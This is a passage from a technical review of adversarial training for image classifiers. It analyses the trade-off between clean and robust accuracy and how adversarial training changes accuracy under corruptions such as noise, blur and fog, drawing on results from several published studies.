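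The robust error is the share of inputs on which an attacker can make the model f fail. The natural error is the share that the model gets wrong without an attack, or 100% minus clean accuracy. The boundary error is the share that the model gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary because they lie within ε of it.

This equation holds for every model and allows both parts to be zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore added an example in which they can't both be zero. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of 50% on both measures. In this example, however, the attacker can move an input to a place where the other label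 is correct, like turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The example therefore has little bearing on changes too small to see.

Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(X),Y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(X),f(X'))\right]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises the model when an attack changes its output, whether or not the original output was correct. Mądry and colleagues' objective has a single term, which compares the output on the attacked image with the correct label. With two terms, a developer can set the weight on robustness through the coefficient 1/λ.

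Zhang and colleagues varied the coefficient for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, and for a small network on MNIST, with a budget of 0.1. They measured robust accuracy with PGD, which gives a looser upper bound than AutoAttack.

| 1/λ | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 robust (%) | MNIST clean (%) | MNIST robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 | 99.4 | 91.1 |
| 0.2 | 89.6 | 37.7 | 99.4 | 92.2 |
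| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 | 99.3 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 99.2 | 95.7 |

On CIFAR-10, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a much larger loss of clean accuracy as the coefficient increases. Raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, robustness improves with almost no loss of clean accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the task being easier.

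The table shows the trade-off for one method on two networks, so it can't rule out classifiers with both better clean accuracy and better robust accuracy. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that some exist. Using the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues, TRADES with a coefficient of 1 reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry's model. Zhang and colleagues also proved that their upper bound on robust error is tight, meaning that some distribution comes arbitrarily close to it, but they did not prove this for natural images.

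### The distance between image classes

In Tsipras's task, the attack works because it makes inputs with different labels indistinguishable. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are more than 2ε apart, no attacker with a budget of ε can turn both into the same picture. To check whether an attacker could do this to real images, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels in four datasets. These included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (part of ImageNet sorted into a few broad groups such as dogs and birds).

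| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest training images | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is greater than 2ε. For these figures, Yang and colleagues left out a few images that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of the 73,257 in SVHN. They did not measure the full 1,000-category ImageNet, where many categories look much more alike.

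Yang and colleagues then proved that if all the possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is always right, even under attacks of size r. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. An attacked picture of a cat is at most r from the original picture. Every picture of a dog is at least 2r from the original, and so at least r from the attacked version. The classifier's scores also change slowly around each image, a property called local Lipschitzness, which they think training should aim for.

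The theorem concerns all possible images, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that nearly identical images from different classes must be rare, since none appear in the test sets, and that high robust accuracy on those test sets should therefore be possible.

This gap in the argument is serious, because data from Tsipras's task would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs almost always differ a lot in at least one of them. We calculate that among 60,000 such inputs, the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 3 apart, over 70 times the budget of 0.04. A classifier could be perfect under attack on those 60,000 inputs, and Tsipras's theorem would still limit how well it did on new ones. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the distribution itself is not separated,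 because normal distributions overlap everywhere, but measuring a sample would not reveal this.

Human vision is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that people are by definition robust to changes they cannot see. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that people score lower than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns to which people are insensitive. Human vision is therefore evidence that a robust classifier can be as accurate as people, but not that it can be as accurate as a network that outperforms them.

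Even when a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, training may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial distributions. A perfectly robust classifier exists for each distribution, and a simple learning method finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy, but this does not make the robust classifier learnable.

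### Losing accuracy for lack of data

Yang and colleagues' training runs suggest that much of the loss arises when networks move from training images to new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and about 93% of them under attack. On test images the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was therefore large enough to satisfy both goals on images it had seen. (This does not rule out a conflict in the data, since a large network could memorise a sample from Tsipras's task too.)

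They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised the accuracy of TRADES with a coefficient of 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. Standard training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so some loss remained. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised both clean and adversarial accuracy for TRADES, but only clean accuracy for ordinary adversarial training.

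Raghunathan and colleagues showed how extra training examples can harm a model even when they are all correct. Their simplest case is a linear model with three inputs. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example has input (0, 0, 1) and output 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the set with the smallest Euclidean length. That set is (0, 0, 1), so only the first weight is wrong.

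Suppose the input (1, 1, 0) is added, also with its correct output, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are now (½, ½, 1). The first weight is closer to the truth, but the second was right before and is now wrong. If the second coordinate of the inputs varies much more than the first, the new error outweighs the improvement. For example, when the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 9, the average squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 2.5.

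In this example, the true weights fit all the data perfectly, so there is no need to choose between accuracy and robustness. The error arises because two examples can't determine three weights, and the learner's preference for small weights leads it to choose the wrong ones. The error disappears with enough examples to determine all three.

Raghunathan and colleagues also used a curve-fitting problem that is closer to adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, and a learner with only a few training points fits a straight line that is nearly right everywhere. Robust training adds slightly shifted copies of each point at the same height. The curve must now be flat around every training point, and a smooth curve that does this has large errors in regions with little data.

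If too little data causes the loss, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a different trend, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training raised clean accuracy with few training images and lowered it with many. The two trends may occur at different training set sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and others in which, for weak attacks, the loss first grows with more data, then shrinks and finally vanishes. For attacks strong enough to change the correct answer, the same analysis predicts a loss even with unlimited data.

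#### Robust self-training

The explanation suggests a remedy, which is to keep the robust model close to the standard model wherever the standard model does well. Robust self-training, which other researchers had introduced to improve robust accuracy, does this in two steps:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled images, and use it to label a large collection of unlabelled ones.
2. Train a new model on both sets, with a loss that rewards agreement with the labels on clean images and on attacked ones.

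The labels from the first step contain some errors, but they carry over what the standard model has learned about images in general. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already shown that, in the staircase problem, a standard model needs only a few labelled points to label the rest well, and that robust self-training removes most of the loss of clean accuracy.

For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard model that supplied the labels, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes outputs without noise, unlimited unlabelled data and attacks that leave the correct output unchanged. Their evidence for neural networks is only experimental. They used 500,000 unlabelled images and attacked CIFAR-10 test images with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.

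| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial training with robust self-training | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES with robust self-training | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Robust self-training raised both clean and robust accuracy for both methods. For adversarial training, it recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy lost, but clean accuracy was still 4.6 points below that of standard self-training, which uses the same unlabelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a variant that trained the model only to keep its predictions on the unlabelled images constant under attack, without matching the standard model's labels. It reached just 83.2% clean accuracy, so the standard model's labels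 seem to matter.

The loss also depends on the threat model. When the attacker could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about a tenth of their width, training against the attack raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Most objects remain recognisable when tilted, so learning to ignore tilts is useful even without an attacker.

### Classifiers that are too simple

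Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposed another explanation, that a robust classifier exists but is more complex than the classifiers searched during training. In his first example, each input value is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With 10,000 values, the sign of their sum matches the label about 97.7% of the time, much as in Tsipras's task.

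The attacker may change each value by up to 0.5. In a typical input labelled +1, the values add up to about 200, and the attack can lower that total by 5,000. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier is vulnerable in this way. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes the attack, because a 1 lowered to 0.5 still rounds to 1, and it keeps its 97.7% accuracy.

The attack destroys information in Tsipras's task but not in Nakkiran's, though the two look similar. Tsipras's weak features vary continuously, so no classifier can distinguish a shift of 0.04 from their normal variation and undo it. Nakkiran's features have only two possible values, so any classifier that can round will recover the originals. He proved that linear classifiers that add up a chosen set of features face a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. That trade-off comes entirely from the restriction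 to simple classifiers.

Rounding is easy to compute, so Nakkiran built a second example in which robustness is extremely hard to compute. Most of the input is a string of random bits, and the label is a complicated function of them. One other value also reveals the label, but its signal is so weak that an attacker can erase it. A standard classifier reads that value and makes no mistakes. A robust classifier has to compute the function from the bits, which takes exponential time for some functions. Nakkiran considers such functions unlikely in nature, but says a function that is just too hard for current networks would have the same effect.

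Raghunathan and colleagues object that modern networks can fit attacked images and even random labels, so they are hardly too simple. Nakkiran had allowed for a weaker version of his hypothesis, in which networks can represent a robust classifier but the usual training methods find simpler ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found something like this on artificial data where a classifier had to use both simple and complex features to resist large attacks. When the attacks were that large, adversarial training produced classifiers that were right only half the time, no better than guessing.

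*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that more complex image classifiers tended to be more robust to four gradient-based attacks, including PGD, but that making a model simpler could also help against Pixle, an attack that relies on the model's scores instead of gradients. This fits Nakkiran's hypothesis for the attacks that adversarial training normally uses, but a correlation between complexity and robustness does not show that simplicity causes the loss of clean accuracy.

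### How far the decision boundary moves

A more recent paper, *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026), compares two ideal classifiers for a two-class task. The Bayes classifier makes the fewest possible errors on clean inputs, and the adversarial classifier makes the fewest under attacks of size ε. The paper places no limit on complexity, so each classifier can divide the input space in any way.

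Let A₀ be the region that the Bayes classifier assigns to one of the classes, and A_ε the region that the adversarial classifier assigns to it. Morris and colleagues proved that

$$d_H(A_\varepsilon,A_0)\le\begin{cases}C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ may have corners}\\ C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ is smooth}\end{cases}$$

The Hausdorff distance d_H is the farthest that any point in one region lies from the other region, measured within a bounded part of the input space. The theorem therefore limits how far adversarial training can move the decision boundary. An earlier bound by two of the same authors shrank as ε to the power 1/(d+2), where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images and a budget ε of 8/255, that expression is about 0.999, which made the bound useless in practice, whereas the square root of ε is 0.18.

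The theorem requires the density of each class, meaning how common its members are around each point, to vary continuously, and at least one class to have some density everywhere. Near the Bayes boundary, the difference between the two densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The boundary can have corners but no infinitely sharp spikes, and the stronger bound requires it to be smooth in a sense that depends on the attacker's norm.

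"Geometric accuracy" in the title means closeness to the Bayes boundary, and the theorem does not directly bound the error rate. A small shift away from that boundary reduces clean accuracy only slightly if few inputs lie near it, and more if many do. The constants C₀ and C₁ also depend on the data, so nobody can use the theorem to calculate how many points of accuracy a CIFAR-10 model must lose.

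Morris and colleagues say the conflict in Tsipras's task affects linear classifiers, and contrast it with their own result for complex ones. This understates Tsipras's theorem, which covers every classifier. The two results are still consistent. The strong feature in Tsipras's task takes only two values, so the inputs have no continuous density and Morris's theorem does not apply to them. Blurring that feature would give it a density, but the theorems would still cover different cases. Morris and colleagues describe how the boundary converges as the budget shrinks and the distribution stays fixed, whereas Tsipras and colleagues set the budget at exactly the size that reverses the weak features.

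A second theorem covers training on a finite sample, but the number of examples it requires grows as 1/ε raised to a power between 1.5 and 3 times the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, it would require a number of examples with thousands of digits. Real images might need far fewer, since they occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, but then they would break the condition that some class has density everywhere. Yang and colleagues' theorem assumes empty space between the classes, which this condition rules out, so no distribution satisfies the assumptions of both theorems.

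### Which claims can be true together

For some distributions, no classifier can resist attacks of a given size without losing clean accuracy. For others, an accurate and robust classifier exists, but training fails to find it because there is too little data or because the search covers only simple classifiers. These claims are compatible, but none of them settles the question for photographs, where the answer depends on how much of a standard network's accuracy comes from patterns faint enough for an attack of size 8/255 to reverse, and on whether patterns that survive the attack could replace them. Nobody can describe the distribution of natural images precisely enough to prove an answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, July 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, still listed as open whether robust training can avoid losing useful but fragile features.

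People are both accurate and robust, so the loss is probably avoidable up to human accuracy. Above that level the question is open, and a network that outperforms people may do so partly by using patterns that a robust network has to ignore. The gains from dropout and unlabelled images show that at least part of the loss in the early models was avoidable. Liu and colleagues therefore go further than the theory supports when they call the trade-off "inherent".

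## Noise, blur and fog: how adversarial training changes the response to image corruptions

In ARES-Bench, adversarial training lowered the score on ImageNet-C, the test set of synthetic corruptions, for all but one architecture. In several studies of smaller images, however, adversarially trained networks were more accurate on average. These averages hide a consistent difference between types of corruption. Adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail, which helps when noise or blur has spoiled that detail but hurts when fog has spoiled the broad pattern of light and dark.

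### Spatial frequency

The Fourier transform splits an image into a sum of striped patterns, each with a spacing, direction and strength. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times its stripes repeat across the image. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so its finest stripes, which alternate with every pixel, repeat 16 times. A low-pass filter removes the high frequencies, which blurs the image, while a high-pass filter removes the low frequencies and leaves faint edges and textures.

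Photographs are strongest at low frequencies, but a classifier can use both low and high frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy stayed above 30% when only low-frequency blobs of colour remained, and reached 50% when only high-frequency detail that people could hardly see remained.

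Yin and colleagues measured which frequencies a corruption affects by subtracting the original image from the corrupted one and applying the Fourier transform to the difference. Random noise changes all frequencies about equally. Photographs have little strength at high frequencies, so noise obscures their fine detail first. Blur also mainly affects fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies.

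### Adding one frequency at a time

Yin and colleagues then tested how networks respond to each frequency separately. They added a single striped pattern to every test image:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here X is the image, U is a pattern of ℓ2 length 1 whose frequency and direction depend on i and j, v is its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Repeating the test for every pattern gives a map of the network's error rate at each frequency. The CIFAR-10 test used 1,000 test images and a strength of 4, eight times the usual ℓ2 attack budget. The test involves no attacker, since the pattern does not depend on the network.

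The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced errors at middle and high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. Gaussian augmentation (training on images with random noise added) had much the same effect. In a further test with noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of either other network.

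The frequencies of the attacks may explain this. PGD attacks on the standard network produced changes with a larger share of high frequencies than photographs have, and a network can resist such changes by ignoring fine detail. The changes shifted towards low frequencies when PGD attacked the adversarially trained network, and their spectrum resembled that of photographs. Filtering out fine detail may still fail as a defence, because the standard network also made errors at middle frequencies, which an attacker could use instead.

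Liu and colleagues measured the reliance on fine detail differently in ARES-Bench. For each image that a network classified correctly, they found the narrowest low-pass filter that still let it give the right answer, then averaged the widths. A lower average means that the network needs less fine detail to recognise an image. Adversarial training lowered the average in all 14 pairs of networks they compared, including from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50 and from 28.1 to 21.6 for SwinB. The average does not measure accuracy under corruption. It also covers only the images each network classified correctly, and adversarially trained networks classify fewer correctly, so some of the drop could come from those images being easier.

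The three XciT transformers had some of the smallest drops, between 2.9 and 4.5. They were also the only networks that lost accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet, which fits the idea that the other networks gained accuracy there by relying less on texture. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that which frequencies a network is sensitive to depends on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method, so a map of one CIFAR-10 network's sensitivity is only a rough guide to others.

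### Results for individual corruptions

Yin and colleagues also tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five levels of severity. The last column is for a network with a low-pass filter in front of it, trained without adversarial examples.

| Images | Standard | Adversarial | Gaussian augmentation | Low-pass filter |
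|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 81.8 | 91.7 | 75.0 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 83.1 | 60.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 87.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 79.1 | 89.3 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 90.6 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 89.8 | 91.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 90.0 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 57.0 | 69.2 |
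| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 81.9 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 82.9 | 83.0 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by about 23 points on glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, and lowered it by about 17 points on fog. The low-pass filter produced a similar pattern of gains and losses. This is good evidence for the frequency explanation, because the filter only removes fine detail.

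Lower clean accuracy accounts for some of the adversarially trained network's losses. The network is nine points less accurate than the standard one on clean images, so its eight-point deficit on brightness doesn't indicate a special weakness. Fog, however, lowers the standard network's accuracy by about 6 points relative to clean images and the adversarially trained network's by about 15.

The evidence on contrast is less consistent. In Yin's figures, reducing contrast lowers accuracy from the clean-image level by fewer points for the adversarially trained network than for the standard one. But *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger gap between the two networks under reduced contrast, with 77.0% for adversarial training and 92.2% for standard training. The two papers report the same score for adversarial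 training but differ by ten points on the standard network, so the size of the harm depends on the standard network used for comparison.

Averages also hide how quickly the harm grows with severity. In the mildest fog, the adversarially trained network in Ford's tests scored 86.8% and the standard one 94.9%, a gap roughly the same as on clean images. In the thickest fog they scored 44.2% and 76.6%, and at the strongest reduction in contrast they scored 55.3% and 85.7%.

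Adversarial training can help or hurt overall depending on how the results are averaged. In Yin's tests, it raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it also raised the mean corruption error, for which lower is better, from 100 to 108. This measure averages the ratios of the network's errors to those of a baseline, here the standard network instead of AlexNet. The error in fog rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7, which outweighs the halving of the error on glass blur.

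#### What frequency does not explain

Yin and colleagues tested whether training on low-frequency noise would correct a network's weakness at low frequencies and so help it in fog. They used noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy in fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest level and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe.

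They suggest that low and high frequencies are not interchangeable. Photographs carry so much information at low frequencies that a network has to use them, whereas it can do without fine detail. Another difference is that their noise had the right amount of each frequency but arranged the patterns at random, regardless of the image.

Reduced contrast may also do harm by making edges faint enough for an attacker to create or erase, which has little to do with frequency. If contrast drops to a fifth, the difference across an edge between grey levels of 100 and 140 shrinks from 40 levels to 8. That is within an attack budget of 8/255, so adversarial training discourages the network from relying on such an edge. This is a conjecture, but it implies that the harm should grow with the budget, and it did in later experiments.

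More recent studies support the frequency explanation without using adversarial training. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) made a ResNet-18 rely more on low frequencies, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 70.8% to 68.8% in fog and from 53.8% to 52.6% at reduced contrast. *FastDINOv2* (2025) trained self-supervised networks on a schedule that increased their reliance on high frequencies, which made them more robust to low-frequency corruptions. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), fog lowered accuracy by as much as 70% on tasks that depend on texture, and removing low-frequency components from the images recovered up to 40%.

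A network can become more resistant to noise without losing accuracy in fog. Yin and colleagues also trained a network with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations, after removing those that change brightness or contrast. This network reached 94.6% accuracy in fog and 95.3% at reduced contrast, and it beat the standard network on all but one of the 15 corruptions.

### Adversarial examples and errors in noise

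The gains on noise have a geometric explanation. Ford and colleagues argued that adversarial examples and errors on images with random noise both arise because the decision boundary lies close to the image. Their argument starts with a flat boundary, like that of a linear classifier.

Suppose every input value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong. The distance from the clean image to the boundary is then

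$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is about 0.23 away.

The noise is much longer than this distance. Its typical length is σ√n for n input values. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with σ = 0.1 the typical length is 0.1 × 388, or about 39. A classifier that fails on only 1% of random changes of that length therefore has an error about 0.23 away, which is about 170 times closer. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the typical noise length is 5.5 and the boundary is still 0.23 away.

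The distances differ so much because an attacker puts the whole change in the direction of the boundary, while nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. The part of the noise that points straight at the boundary is a single random number with standard deviation 0.1, however many pixels the image has, and it exceeds 0.23 only 1% of the time.

The formula also shows how demanding adversarial robustness is. To keep a flat decision boundary 0.5 away from an image (the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10), a classifier can misclassify only about one in 3.5 million noisy copies of that image at σ = 0.1.

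Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most, and its nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicted from the noise results. PGD can miss nearer errors, but the greater distance is consistent with training against the worst change instead of the average one.

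A second result follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. If a classifier fails on a share μ of noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For the median distance to exceed this bound, the classifier must make fewer errors on noisy copies. The bound applies to distances from noisy images and does not guarantee that clean images are equally close to an error.

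Adversarial training does not guarantee better accuracy on noisy images. On MNIST, a network adversarially trained by Mądry's group was 78.2% accurate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. With random pixels blacked out, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. Ford and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the network learning to threshold pixel values, which protects against small changes but leaves a decision boundary that is far from flat.

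Ford and colleagues also used the connection to test published defences. Several had appeared to work only because they hid the gradients that attacks need, and none of these improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Testing a defence in noise takes much less work than attacking it, and can expose this kind of failure early.

Their conclusion that the two research communities are working on "essentially the same problem" goes too far. Their argument covers only random noise, and they found large losses in fog and at reduced contrast in their own tests.

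### Whether the two kinds of robustness are independent

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five broad groups of ImageNet categories, such as birds and dogs. They scored robustness to each type of perturbation by dividing accuracy on perturbed images by accuracy on clean images, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

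Laugros and colleagues found that a standard network scored an average of 0.85 over ten perturbations, while four adversarially trained networks, each using a different attack, averaged 0.84 or 0.85. A network trained on all ten perturbations averaged 0.97, but it scored only 0.01 under a PGD attack with full access to the network, compared with 0.00 for the standard network. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

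The individual scores do not support the idea that adversarial robustness and robustness to corruptions are independent. For the network trained against PGD, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 on Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 on blur. It fell from 0.87 to 0.75 on contrast, from 0.94 to 0.87 on brightness and from 0.89 to 0.81 on shifted images. Adversarial training had large effects in both directions, which cancelled in the average. This pattern is close to the one Yin and colleagues found.

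The choice of perturbations explains much of the difference between the averages. Laugros and colleagues included only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because networks that resist one kind tend to resist the others. In Yin's test, eight of the 15 corruptions were noise or blur. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on those eight by 9.3 points and lowered it on the other seven by 2.8. A benchmark with fewer kinds of noise and blur would have shown a smaller gain or none.

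The failure in the other direction, from noise training to adversarial robustness, is easier to accept. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise gives moderate protection against small attacks, but Laugros and colleagues used attacks with budgets of up to about 12.8/255. Moving the decision boundary back a little would not be enough to withstand those.

### Choosing a smaller budget

Most of these studies used networks trained with a budget chosen to resist attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, instead chose the budget for accuracy on corrupted images. Their standard ResNet-18 scored 74.6% on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, while a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%. The best ℓ2 budget, 0.1, gave 83.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points.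 It also made the network's confidence a better guide to its accuracy on corrupted images.

The next table shows accuracy in per cent for different ℓ2 budgets, with a budget of zero meaning standard training.

| Images | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 60.1 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
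| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Adversarial training with a very small perturbation budget provides most of the gain in accuracy on noisy images. It also lowers accuracy on images with fog or reduced contrast, and larger budgets lower it further. Average accuracy across corruptions therefore rises and then falls as the budget grows.

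The flat-boundary formula suggests how training against changes of length 0.1 can help with noise many times longer. If the boundary moves back by 0.1, from 0.23 to 0.33, the error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 falls from 1% to about 0.04%.

Kireev and colleagues also explain why adversarial training can beat Gaussian augmentation. In high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have almost the same length, σ√n. If a network is trained only on noisy images, nearly all its examples therefore lie in a thin shell around each original image, and training doesn't control its behavior closer to the image. A network trained with σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level and a higher loss on cleaner images. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the attacker may choose any change up to the budget, including none.

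Leaving half of the training images clean largely fixes the problem. With the best noise level for each method, this raised Gaussian augmentation's score on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, above adversarial training's 83.4%. But CIFAR-10-C includes Gaussian noise, so that network had already trained on one of the test corruptions.

### How far the budget explains the disagreement

The main results on average performance are easier to compare side by side.

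| Study | Test images | ℓ∞ budget | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | 8/255 | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | 8/255 | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C | 1/255 | 74.6% | 82.7% |
| Kireev and colleagues | ImageNet-100-C | best of eight | 47.5% | 47.7% |
| Laugros and colleagues | Ten perturbations of ImageNet pictures | 1.3/255 to 12.8/255 | 0.85 | 0.84 to 0.85 |

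In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the perturbation budget determines whether adversarial training helps or hurts on average. The budget isn't the only factor, because at 8/255 Ford and colleagues found a gain where Kireev and colleagues found a small loss. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the network and training settings. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) ranked adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, and ordinary adversarial training came second, 0.57% behind the paper's own method. Because this ranking covers only adversarially trained networks, it can't show whether any of them beats standard training.

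The benefit nearly disappears on larger images. On the corrupted version of ImageNet-100, which has 100 ImageNet categories, training with the best ℓ∞ budget gained 0.2 points and training with the best ℓ2 budget gained 0.9. The eight ℓ∞ budgets included 4/255, which Liu and colleagues used for ARES-Bench, so the losses in ARES-Bench are less surprising than the CIFAR-10 results would suggest. Kireev and colleagues call adversarial training a strong baseline against corruptions, but their evidence comes mainly from CIFAR-10.

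The file format also affects results on ImageNet-C, because the published images are JPEGs and compression adds faint artefacts. Ford and colleagues found that a network trained with Gaussian augmentation scored 57% on the strongest Gaussian noise when they added the noise directly, but 10% on the published files. In the thickest fog, augmentation lowered accuracy by 11 points without compression and by fewer than three with it. Studies that use different versions of the images can therefore produce different results for the same training method.

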